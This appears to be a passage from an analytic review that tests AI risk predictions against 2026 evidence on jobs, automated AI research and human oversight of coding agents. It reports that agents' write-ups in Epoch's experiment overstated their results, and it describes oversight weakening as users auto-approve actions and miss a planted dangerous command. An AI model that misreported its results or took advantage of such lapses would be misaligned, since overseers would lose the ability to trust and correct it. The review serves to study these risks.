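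Hendrycks and colleagues underestimated how much demand for limits there would be inside the companies. They thought employees' values were no match for competitive pressure. Three years later, more than a thousand of those employees had signed a public request for limits, and their chief executives were repeating it. But none of this has yet slowed the industry as a whole, and the Overview never relied on developers' good intentions to slow it.

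The claim that rivals cannot end the race without outside rules has **partly held**. They have failed to end it so far, but they began publicly pushing for a slowdown only in the summer of 2026, and one of them was willing to pause alone. The Overview's three remedies are **untested** because no binding rule yet limits how fast the leading developers may train their models.

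## Have companies replaced workers with AI, and has mass unemployment followed?

The AI race affects other businesses through the products they buy. Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that companies would face pressure to replace their staff with AI, that those choosing not to adopt it "would likely be out-competed", and that mass unemployment could follow.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A company can cut staff without gaining anything, and unemployment may not rise if the people it dismisses find other work.

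The Overview quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who said in 1952 that machines would replace more and more workers. Many new jobs were created over the next seventy years, even as new machines were introduced. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that human-level AI would differ from earlier technologies, which made workers more productive, because it could by definition do everything a person could. It could also work around the clock, in as many copies as its owner wanted. Their warning about mass unemployment therefore depends on AI that can do whole jobs, and today's AI may or may not be close to that.

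### Who uses AI at work

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American workplaces use AI. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. More than half of workplaces with over 250 employees expect to use AI within six months, while growth in AI use has slowed among those with fewer than ten. The overall share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier. Comparisons with 2023 are harder because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI use in any business function.

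Most of these businesses do not seem to be replacing people. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* summarises a Census Bureau study of late 2025 and early 2026, when 18% of firms used AI. About two thirds of those firms mainly used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% of firms reported AI-related job cuts. But a firm that cancelled planned hiring might well report no job cuts.

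AI's effects should appear sooner in freelance work, because a client can stop using freelancers without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA. They followed 49,610 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models.

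Clients also changed how they chose freelancers. Education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, and the hourly rate became more useful. This looks like the pressure Hendrycks and colleagues described, although here it falls on workers competing with one another. Still, a 7% drop is modest for a market in which clients can quickly switch to a chatbot.

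Some freelancers have gained. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its products benefit workers, but its finding is compatible with the UCLA one, since clients can spend less on routine writing and more on people who can build things with AI.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

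Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month among roughly 160 million American workers. The count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Using a model that tries to include such effects, Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. Over a year, that would come to less than 0.1% of American workers.

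Companies' explanations for their layoffs are also unreliable. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, a record and about 40% of that month's total. In October it recorded 1,265, a 97% drop, although AI had not become less capable. A few large announcements can make up most of a month's total, and some executives may mention AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. Companies now cite market and economic conditions more often than any other reason for cuts in 2026.

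In April, Andy Challenger, of the same firm, suggested another connection. He said that the money for people's roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over their work. Most of the biggest spenders on data centres now invest more than their operations bring in, and cutting payroll is one way to save money. If Challenger is right, some people have lost their jobs because of spending on AI, before AI could do their work. Competition would still be partly responsible, but it would be the competition to build AI rather than the pressure on ordinary employers that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind when they compared those employers to clothing makers.

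It is hard to show that competition caused the other cuts, because a company with no rivals would also like a smaller wage bill. Good evidence would be an employer that wanted to keep its staff but cut them after a competitor had automated the same work. The available evidence is more indirect. Lichtenberg reports that over half of the listed American IT companies in one broad share index mentioned AI and labour together when presenting their third-quarter results. This suggests that investors want to hear about savings on staff, and a company can face that demand even if its competitors have done nothing.

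The claim that companies will face pressure to replace people with AI has **partly held**. Some companies have cut jobs and named AI as the reason, and clients are buying less of the freelance work that AI does well. But most firms that use AI say they use it mainly to help staff, and there is little evidence that the companies cutting jobs were responding to rivals.

### Do companies with AI beat companies without it?

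Most companies that use AI have not gained the kind of advantage that industrial looms had over manual ones, so they pose little threat to rivals that don't use it. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, and that share had not grown. These are companies' own estimates, and even a tiny effect counts.

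It is also unclear whether AI saves its users time. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who used AI worked 90 minutes more per day than those who didn't. But the busiest people may be the most likely to try AI, so this doesn't show that AI caused the longer hours.

About three quarters of American workplaces do not use AI and are still in business. Their survival is limited evidence against the prediction, because many are small businesses such as hairdressers and plumbers, whose competitors have little use for AI either, and because a company can lose customers for years before it closes. A better test would compare sales over time at similar companies in the same industry that did and did not adopt AI. Even that comparison could mislead, because well-run companies tend to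 adopt new technology early and might have outgrown the others anyway.

The claim that companies without AI will be out-competed is **untested**. Hendrycks and colleagues were describing a time when AI does employees' work better and more cheaply, which is not yet the case for most employers. Computing and publishing are the best places to look for early evidence, since most companies there already use AI.

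### Unemployment and payrolls

The United States does not have mass unemployment. In November 2026, its unemployment rate was 4.03%, the lowest since January 2025, and 80.7% of people of prime working age had a job (Berger 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*).

Payrolls fell by 6,000 in the same month. Gould points out in *A weakening labor market* that the government also lowered its figures for September and October by 57,000 and 21,000. In *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, Baker (2026) thinks people have exaggerated the importance of the fall. Net immigration is close to zero, so the workforce is hardly growing, and a normal month now adds perhaps 30,000 to 60,000 jobs instead of the 150,000 to 200,000 people used to expect. Baker sees only limited evidence that AI has affected the labour market.

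The workforce is growing slowly, so a small monthly loss of jobs is no longer a sign of serious trouble in the labor market. Low unemployment is also weaker evidence that employers are hiring normally, because fewer new people are looking for work.

Goldman Sachs found that parts of the economy that use more AI have weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, according to Lichtenberg, and it calls the relationship statistically significant. It thinks AI is holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers as a whole.

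These figures don't show that AI is the cause. Many technology companies hired heavily after the pandemic, and borrowing then became much more expensive, so AI may have prolonged a slump that began for other reasons. AI is a more plausible cause in customer service, because chatbots do some of the same work. Someone who leaves a customer service job for a worse-paid one is not counted as unemployed.

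AI has also created work. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, compared with the trend in construction as a whole. That is more than the bank's count of AI layoffs, but subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, because the first is an estimate of extra jobs and the second is a partial count of dismissals. The building work is also temporary, and people who lose their jobs to AI, such as graphic designers, can't easily become electricians.

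### How economists separate AI from everything else

A fall in hiring could come from AI, interest rates, weak sales or many other causes. Economists try to isolate AI's effect by comparing workers whose work AI can do with similar workers whose work it can't.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. It grouped occupations by their exposure to AI and compared employment across the groups, controlling for what was happening at each company.

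In a made-up example, a company employs 100 young people in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming, and 100 in less exposed jobs, such as warehouse work. Two years later, it employs 76 in the exposed jobs and 90 in the less exposed ones. Weak sales could explain why both groups shrank. But if weak sales had affected them equally, the exposed jobs would also have 90 people left. They have about 16% fewer than that, and AI is one explanation for the difference.

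In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the task itself instead of helping a person do it. The results were similar when they excluded technology companies, and when they excluded jobs that can be done remotely. They revised the paper in August 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, gives the newer estimate of the gap as about 19%. Brynjolfsson and ADP now also track entry-level work on a live dashboard, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*.

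This is the best evidence that AI has reduced employment for a particular group, but it has two weaknesses. The method controls for shocks that affect a whole company, but not those that affect only its exposed jobs. When borrowing is expensive, for example, a retailer may cancel its software projects while keeping its warehouses fully staffed. Leaving out technology companies does not solve this, because retailers and banks employ programmers too. The gap is also relative, so it does not mean that 19% of the jobs have disappeared. It would widen if companies hired more young people for less exposed jobs, even if nobody lost an exposed one.

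New graduates have had similar trouble. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by how exposed their subjects are to AI. Among graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump in the summer of 2026, and didn't rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. They used the government's monthly household survey up to August 2026, and thought 2026 might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show.

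The official unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can miss graduates who have given up. Fairlie and Wu added those who said they wanted a job. The resulting rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

These findings can both be true. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed but earns less, which lowers earnings in the Census study without raising unemployment in Fairlie and Wu's. Fairlie and Wu's main results also cover all recent graduates, including nurses and teachers, and a survey that broad can easily miss a problem confined to a few subjects. Their study makes a dramatic rise in graduate unemployment unlikely, but some graduates could still be in serious trouble.

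Studies disagree more sharply about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies adjusted mainly by employing fewer people, not by paying them less. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper for the investment company Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to measure exposure in 321 occupations. They found instead that real wage growth in the most exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment.

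This may be partly because Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations, where the loss of some entry-level jobs could easily be too small to show in the total. Their wage result is harder to attribute to AI. They found the largest declines among service workers and the lowest paid, and none among top earners, many of whom work in offices and use AI heavily. Wages at the bottom had risen unusually fast during the recovery from the pandemic, so a return to normal could be mistaken for harm caused by AI.

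Older workers are affected too, and they seem to suffer more than young people when they do lose a job. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found displaced workers aged 35 and over were hurt the most and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer.

### Testing AI on real freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety has helped to measure whether AI can automate work, a concern in its 2023 papers. With the data company Scale AI, it built the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Mazeika and Hendrycks, two of the Overview's three authors, worked on it.

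The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, collected 550 projects, mostly samples of the freelancers' past work, and kept 240 after checking and filtering them. Each project includes a client's brief, the files needed and a professional's finished work. The projects range from architecture and product design to video, audio and data analysis. The typical project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

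For each project, an AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects acceptably (2.5%). The most common problem was amateurish work, followed by missing or unfinished parts, such as videos that ended too early. Agents did better at sound effects, logos and written reports. The Center had warned about automation, so its willingness to publish such a low score makes its later scores more believable.

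Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The table compares the models from that round with the original leader.

| Agent | Projects completed acceptably | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 |
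| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 |

Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%, but it covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). If the model had failed the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6% and ranked first.

Some of the increase comes from a better set-up. In 2026 the agents had up to 24 hours per project and over 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work so that the first could improve it. This is a fair test of what AI can do, since a company that wanted to replace a freelancer would use the best tools available.

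The spending limits matter more for the prediction about jobs. Fable 5's limit was three quarters of the price of a typical project, and a client would still have had to pay someone to check the result. The agent may often have spent much less. But an employer saves little by automating a $200 project for $150, so some projects that AI completes acceptably may not be worth automating yet.

Checking the work is also hard to automate. The Center built an AI judge, adjusted it to match human evaluators on earlier AI models and then tried it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model and illustrate a redesigned bathroom. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the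 right software, a kind of task that AI agents are still bad at.

The index is only a rough guide to how many jobs AI could do. It leaves out physical work, work that involves talking to clients, and projects whose results take a long time to appear. Such work takes up much of the day in many jobs, so AI working alone could probably do a smaller share of all work than of the projects in the index. But the index also leaves out some of the programming that AI does well, and an agent that fails a project may still have done most of it. The best score is probably out of date, because Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since July.

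Partial success is common in other work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading scheme. When one of Epoch's researchers had earlier tried to automate his own job, the attempt failed on every task. This is quick progress, but a person still has to find and fix what the AI gets wrong.

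### Why job losses have been smaller than the progress in AI

A job usually consists of several tasks, so when AI automates some of them, someone still has to do the rest. If AI takes over a fifth of each person's work in a team of ten, the company in theory needs only eight people. But to cut two, it would have to divide their remaining tasks among the others, who may lack the skills or know different customers. It could also keep all ten and take on more work. In *AI and the Job Market*, Lorica (2026) concludes from the evidence up to August that AI is changing work faster than it is changing employment.

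Reorganising takes time even when it is profitable, because a company has to choose tools, connect them to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and retrain its staff.

Companies can also shrink without laying anyone off. If 10% of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces half of them, it loses 5% of its jobs a year. This hurts the people it would have hired, who are often young. That fits the payroll records, in which employment fell for the youngest workers and held steady for experienced ones. Because jobs can disappear this way, hiring deserves more attention than layoffs.

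AI's effect on employment may be delayed. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). When business is good, employers can avoid the cost and bad feeling of dismissing people. In a recession they have to cut costs anyway, and they may find afterwards that they don't need to refill the jobs. The one in 11 workers Goldman says AI could displace would be about 14.5 million people, roughly 70 times the number of layoffs companies have attributed to AI so far. If Briggs is right, low unemployment in a growing economy is a poor guide to what AI will do to jobs in the next recession.

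The effects do seem to be spreading. In August 2026, Goldman described them as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Wilkins reports that Goldman, in a late October memo, also found them outside the technology industry, in finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Displaced workers in these industries might still find other jobs, as people usually have after earlier waves of automation. The Overview predicts a different outcome, arguing that AI would eventually be able to do those other jobs too.

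The claim that AI could lead to mass unemployment is **untested**. Unemployment is low, but Hendrycks and colleagues based their warning on human-level agents. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026 failed about five in six projects, so agents have not reached that level. The claim will look wrong if agents come to do most work of this kind cheaply and employment stays high even through a recession.

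## Is AI taking over AI research?

AI agents still fail at most ordinary freelance projects, but they do a growing share of the work at the companies that build them. Hendrycks and colleagues singled out AI research among the jobs that AI might automate, because better AI could help build better AI. They warned that progress could speed up until "humans are no longer the driving force" behind AI development.

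They illustrated this with a thought experiment. Once an AI could do AI research, its developer could run 10,000 copies of it, each working 100 times faster than a person.

### What a million researchers could do

Those copies would do the work of a million researchers. They might even get more done than a million people, because people would spend much of their time coordinating. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person.

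But progress in AI also depends on computing power. Researchers often test an idea by training a model with it, and a researcher who thinks 100 times faster still waits a week for a week-long training run. The 10,000 copies would have to share the available chips, some of which would be busy running the copies themselves. They would also need good judgement about which ideas to test, and copies of the same AI would probably have the same blind spots.

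The remaining work limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI makes a share f of the work instant and the rest takes as long as before, research can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). For example, if AI removes 46 hours from a 100-hour project, 54 remain, so the project goes 100/54, or about 1.85, times as fast.

| Share of the work made instant | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
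| 46% | 1.85 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | 50 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The 46% is only illustrative, since it comes from an OpenAI study of how often agents finish certain tasks that don't cover all of research. The lower rows are more relevant to the thought experiment. If people still had to do 2% of the work at their old speed, research could go at most 50 times faster, however many copies the developer ran.

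The formula may be too strict, because it assumes that plentiful labour can't make up for scarce chips. It can to some extent, for instance if agents design smaller experiments or catch mistakes before a long training run. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. In this model, a company with a thousand times the labour and the same chips would make discoveries about 32 times as fast, at least until it ran out of easy ones. The thought experiment leaves out important limits, but the change could be enormous even with them.

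### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had one. The company's post, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes that researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and would need less supervision.

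The AI intern needed a lot of human direction. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

A follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finished tasks without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

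Agents' success rates vary widely by task, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. So even programming, which AI generally does well, includes work that agents usually can't finish alone.

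OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they chose to delegate to agents. If they had learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would have risen even if the models hadn't improved. They may also have begun delegating harder tasks, which would make the models' progress look smaller than it was.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. The staff figure implies that 60 people with agents can do about as much as 100 without them, which would make each person roughly 1.7 times as productive. Respondents would give up a smaller share of computing power than of staff, which suggests that computing power is the scarcer resource. The question was hypothetical, though.

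OpenAI's researchers were less impressed with the agents' judgement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they complained of "AI slop" and said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out within three months of GPT-6 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

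### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons can be used to compare AI models across companies and over several years. To measure one, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of the tasks. A model with a four-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and more of the shorter ones. The model itself may take much more or much less than four hours.

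*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In a year, the horizon would grow a little more than threefold at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in 2026, when they were measured on a new, harder set of tasks.

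A 27-hour task would take a person more than three working days. But when a model fails half the time, someone still has to work out which of its results to trust. METR's long tasks also have answers that a computer can check, while it takes months of work to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

METR therefore added some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, but a research manager can learn little from a 27-hour time horizon about how well they do them.

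### Has research itself sped up?

Agents could finish many more tasks without speeding up AI progress if the tasks were unimportant or other work held up the results. METR looked for an effect on progress at Anthropic between August and October 2026 by interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

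METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But METR couldn't run an experiment in which Anthropic did the same research without AI, and outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions.

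Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to company figures reported by The Rundown AI. Anthropic weighted tasks by how long they would take people, and counted Claude as leading a task when it did most of the work from a broad prompt under supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings.

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the speed-up under the formula would be only 1.35 times. That is less than METR's estimate, but Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and Anthropic can do more of the kinds of work that AI speeds up.

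Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. Under the square-root model, a speed-up of that size takes four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times once the easier discoveries have been made.

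Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate but is far above the 1.7 times implied by OpenAI's survey. The companies have different models, and neither number comes from a controlled measurement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned whether Anthropic's staff surveys correspond to any clear kind of speed-up. METR's estimate is better evidence because it starts from the models' performance, but the tenfold figure depends on Cotra's assumptions about how labour and chips combine.

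### Can AI invent a better method?

Epoch AI tested the part of research that these measurements mostly miss. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people had recently published. The agents had never seen that technique, which trains an AI to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. They could run their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

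GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about models' ability to invent.

The comparison was harsh in that Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and most people who tried to invent a better one would probably fail too. The comparison also used only one method, and agents might do better on another. Still, a company that wanted to hand its research over to AI would need systems that sometimes find such methods and report honestly when they haven't.

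Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Agents are better at engineering than at judgement partly because of how developers train them. The trial and error that works well for programming is impractical for choosing research directions, where checking a single answer may take months and a lot of computing power. So AI has improved much faster at building and running experiments than at choosing them.

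As agents produce more work, people have more to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it revised 14 of the manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error and its consequences. Mathematicians can find such errors by following the argument, but AI researchers may have to repeat an expensive experiment.

### Would they automate research without rivals?

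Companies would want cheaper and faster research even if they had no competitors. Researchers also use agents partly for convenience. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI also hopes an automated researcher could work on safety and build defences against dangerous AI.

Competition does more to explain the hurry. OpenAI has set a date for its automated researcher, though it acknowledges that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself. It says it will slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable. But a company that waits risks falling behind, because a new model typically leads for about seven weeks and a rival whose research goes twice as fast could soon build up a large advantage. Anthropic evidently sees its methods as a competitive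 advantage, since it kept evidence that might have sped up other developers out of METR's report. The employees who asked the US government for tools to pace automated development would have had less reason to ask if each company felt free to set its own speed.

The claim that AI would automate AI research has **partly held**. Agents now do much of the engineering at leading developers and have probably sped up progress at Anthropic. Competition has added to the pressure to move quickly. The prediction that humans will no longer be the driving force is **untested**, because agents can't yet reliably choose and judge research. Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra is an early sign that they could become able to.

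## Are people handing decisions to AI agents and checking them less?

In the natural selection paper, Hendrycks predicted that people, driven by competition, would stop checking AI carefully once they found little to correct. The Overview added that people could gradually come to depend on AI and lose the skills to manage without it.

### Who uses agents

Much of the public data on agent use comes from Anthropic, which can analyse how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and the models it supplies to other companies' products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified about a million actions by agents in those products. Nearly half were in software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and other fields each made up a few percent at most. Coding takes many small steps, so counting actions probably exaggerates its share of agent use.

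The users of AI agents are becoming more varied. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People in software jobs were the largest group, but managers, salespeople and lawyers were among the fastest-growing groups. Writing and data analysis doubled to about 20% of sessions.

These figures describe one developer's customers, and Claude classified the data. The second study also leaves out agents that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. Those agents probably get the least supervision.

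### Approving without looking

At the time of the February study, Claude Code by default asked for permission before each action, such as running a command, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work an agent does between one instruction and the next. Anthropic concludes that these users had changed how they supervised, letting the agent work and stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, since good managers also supervise people without approving everything they do.

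But an agent that never stops for permission can do more in each turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. Anthropic later found averages of 5 actions per turn for novices at a task and 12 for experts. If those averages also held for newer and experienced users, experienced users would interrupt less often per action (once per 133 actions, compared with once per 100 for newer users), even though they interrupt more often per turn.

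By the summer, users were approving 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests they saved their attention for bigger decisions.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, to see whether they would notice. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Hendrycks had imagined overseers losing interest after months or years, but these testers did so within one session.

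Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an AI classifier that checks each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. It said that auto mode was safer than manual approval and that business customers who adopted it produced about 25% more code changes.

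Anthropic ran this experiment on its own product. The testers also had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs, and people may be more careful with their own work. But evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment's result. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

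For some users the classifier is an extra check, since a quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with permission requests switched off. The new risk is that a blind spot in the classifier, like the one Anthropic overlooked in its biological safeguards, affects every customer who relies on it, rather than just one project, as a person's lapse would. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

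### A company that doubled its output

Programmers usually have a colleague read each change before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Ten months later, they had nearly doubled it, and AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

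| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Total number of changes, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |

The total number of changes roughly tripled, so although people commented on about two thirds more changes than before, these made up a smaller share of the total. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Each reviewer had twice as many changes to handle, and mostly coped by approving more of them without comment.

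The share of its changes that the company had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure misses many defects. A company undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking at each change.

Security flaws are especially easy to miss because a program can work well until someone attacks it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Code written almost entirely by agents had about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code people wrote themselves. An automated scanner counted the flaws, and some of the gap may exist because people leave agents alone mainly on projects where security matters little. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge quality only by how often a company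 reverses its changes.

The same developers were handing over more work. Agents wrote virtually all the code in under 20% of sessions in February 2026 and in over 50% in the study's most recent months. Hendrycks expected oversight to fade once AI no longer needed correcting, but these developers delegated more while still correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure in 45.7% of turns.

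### Checking a million lines

The translation of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how someone can supervise code without reading most of it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner supervised as many as 64 copies of Claude in May 2026 as they translated Bun's 535,496 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. The translation added about a million lines, or more than 60 a minute, day and night, so he could not have read them all.

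Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun already had a test suite that made over a million checks and worked with either language. Two AI reviewers also examined each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner read samples, and when he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

The new version introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed, and removed 128 old ones. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had reason to present the project favourably. But the tests checked the code more strictly than a tired colleague skimming each change would have.

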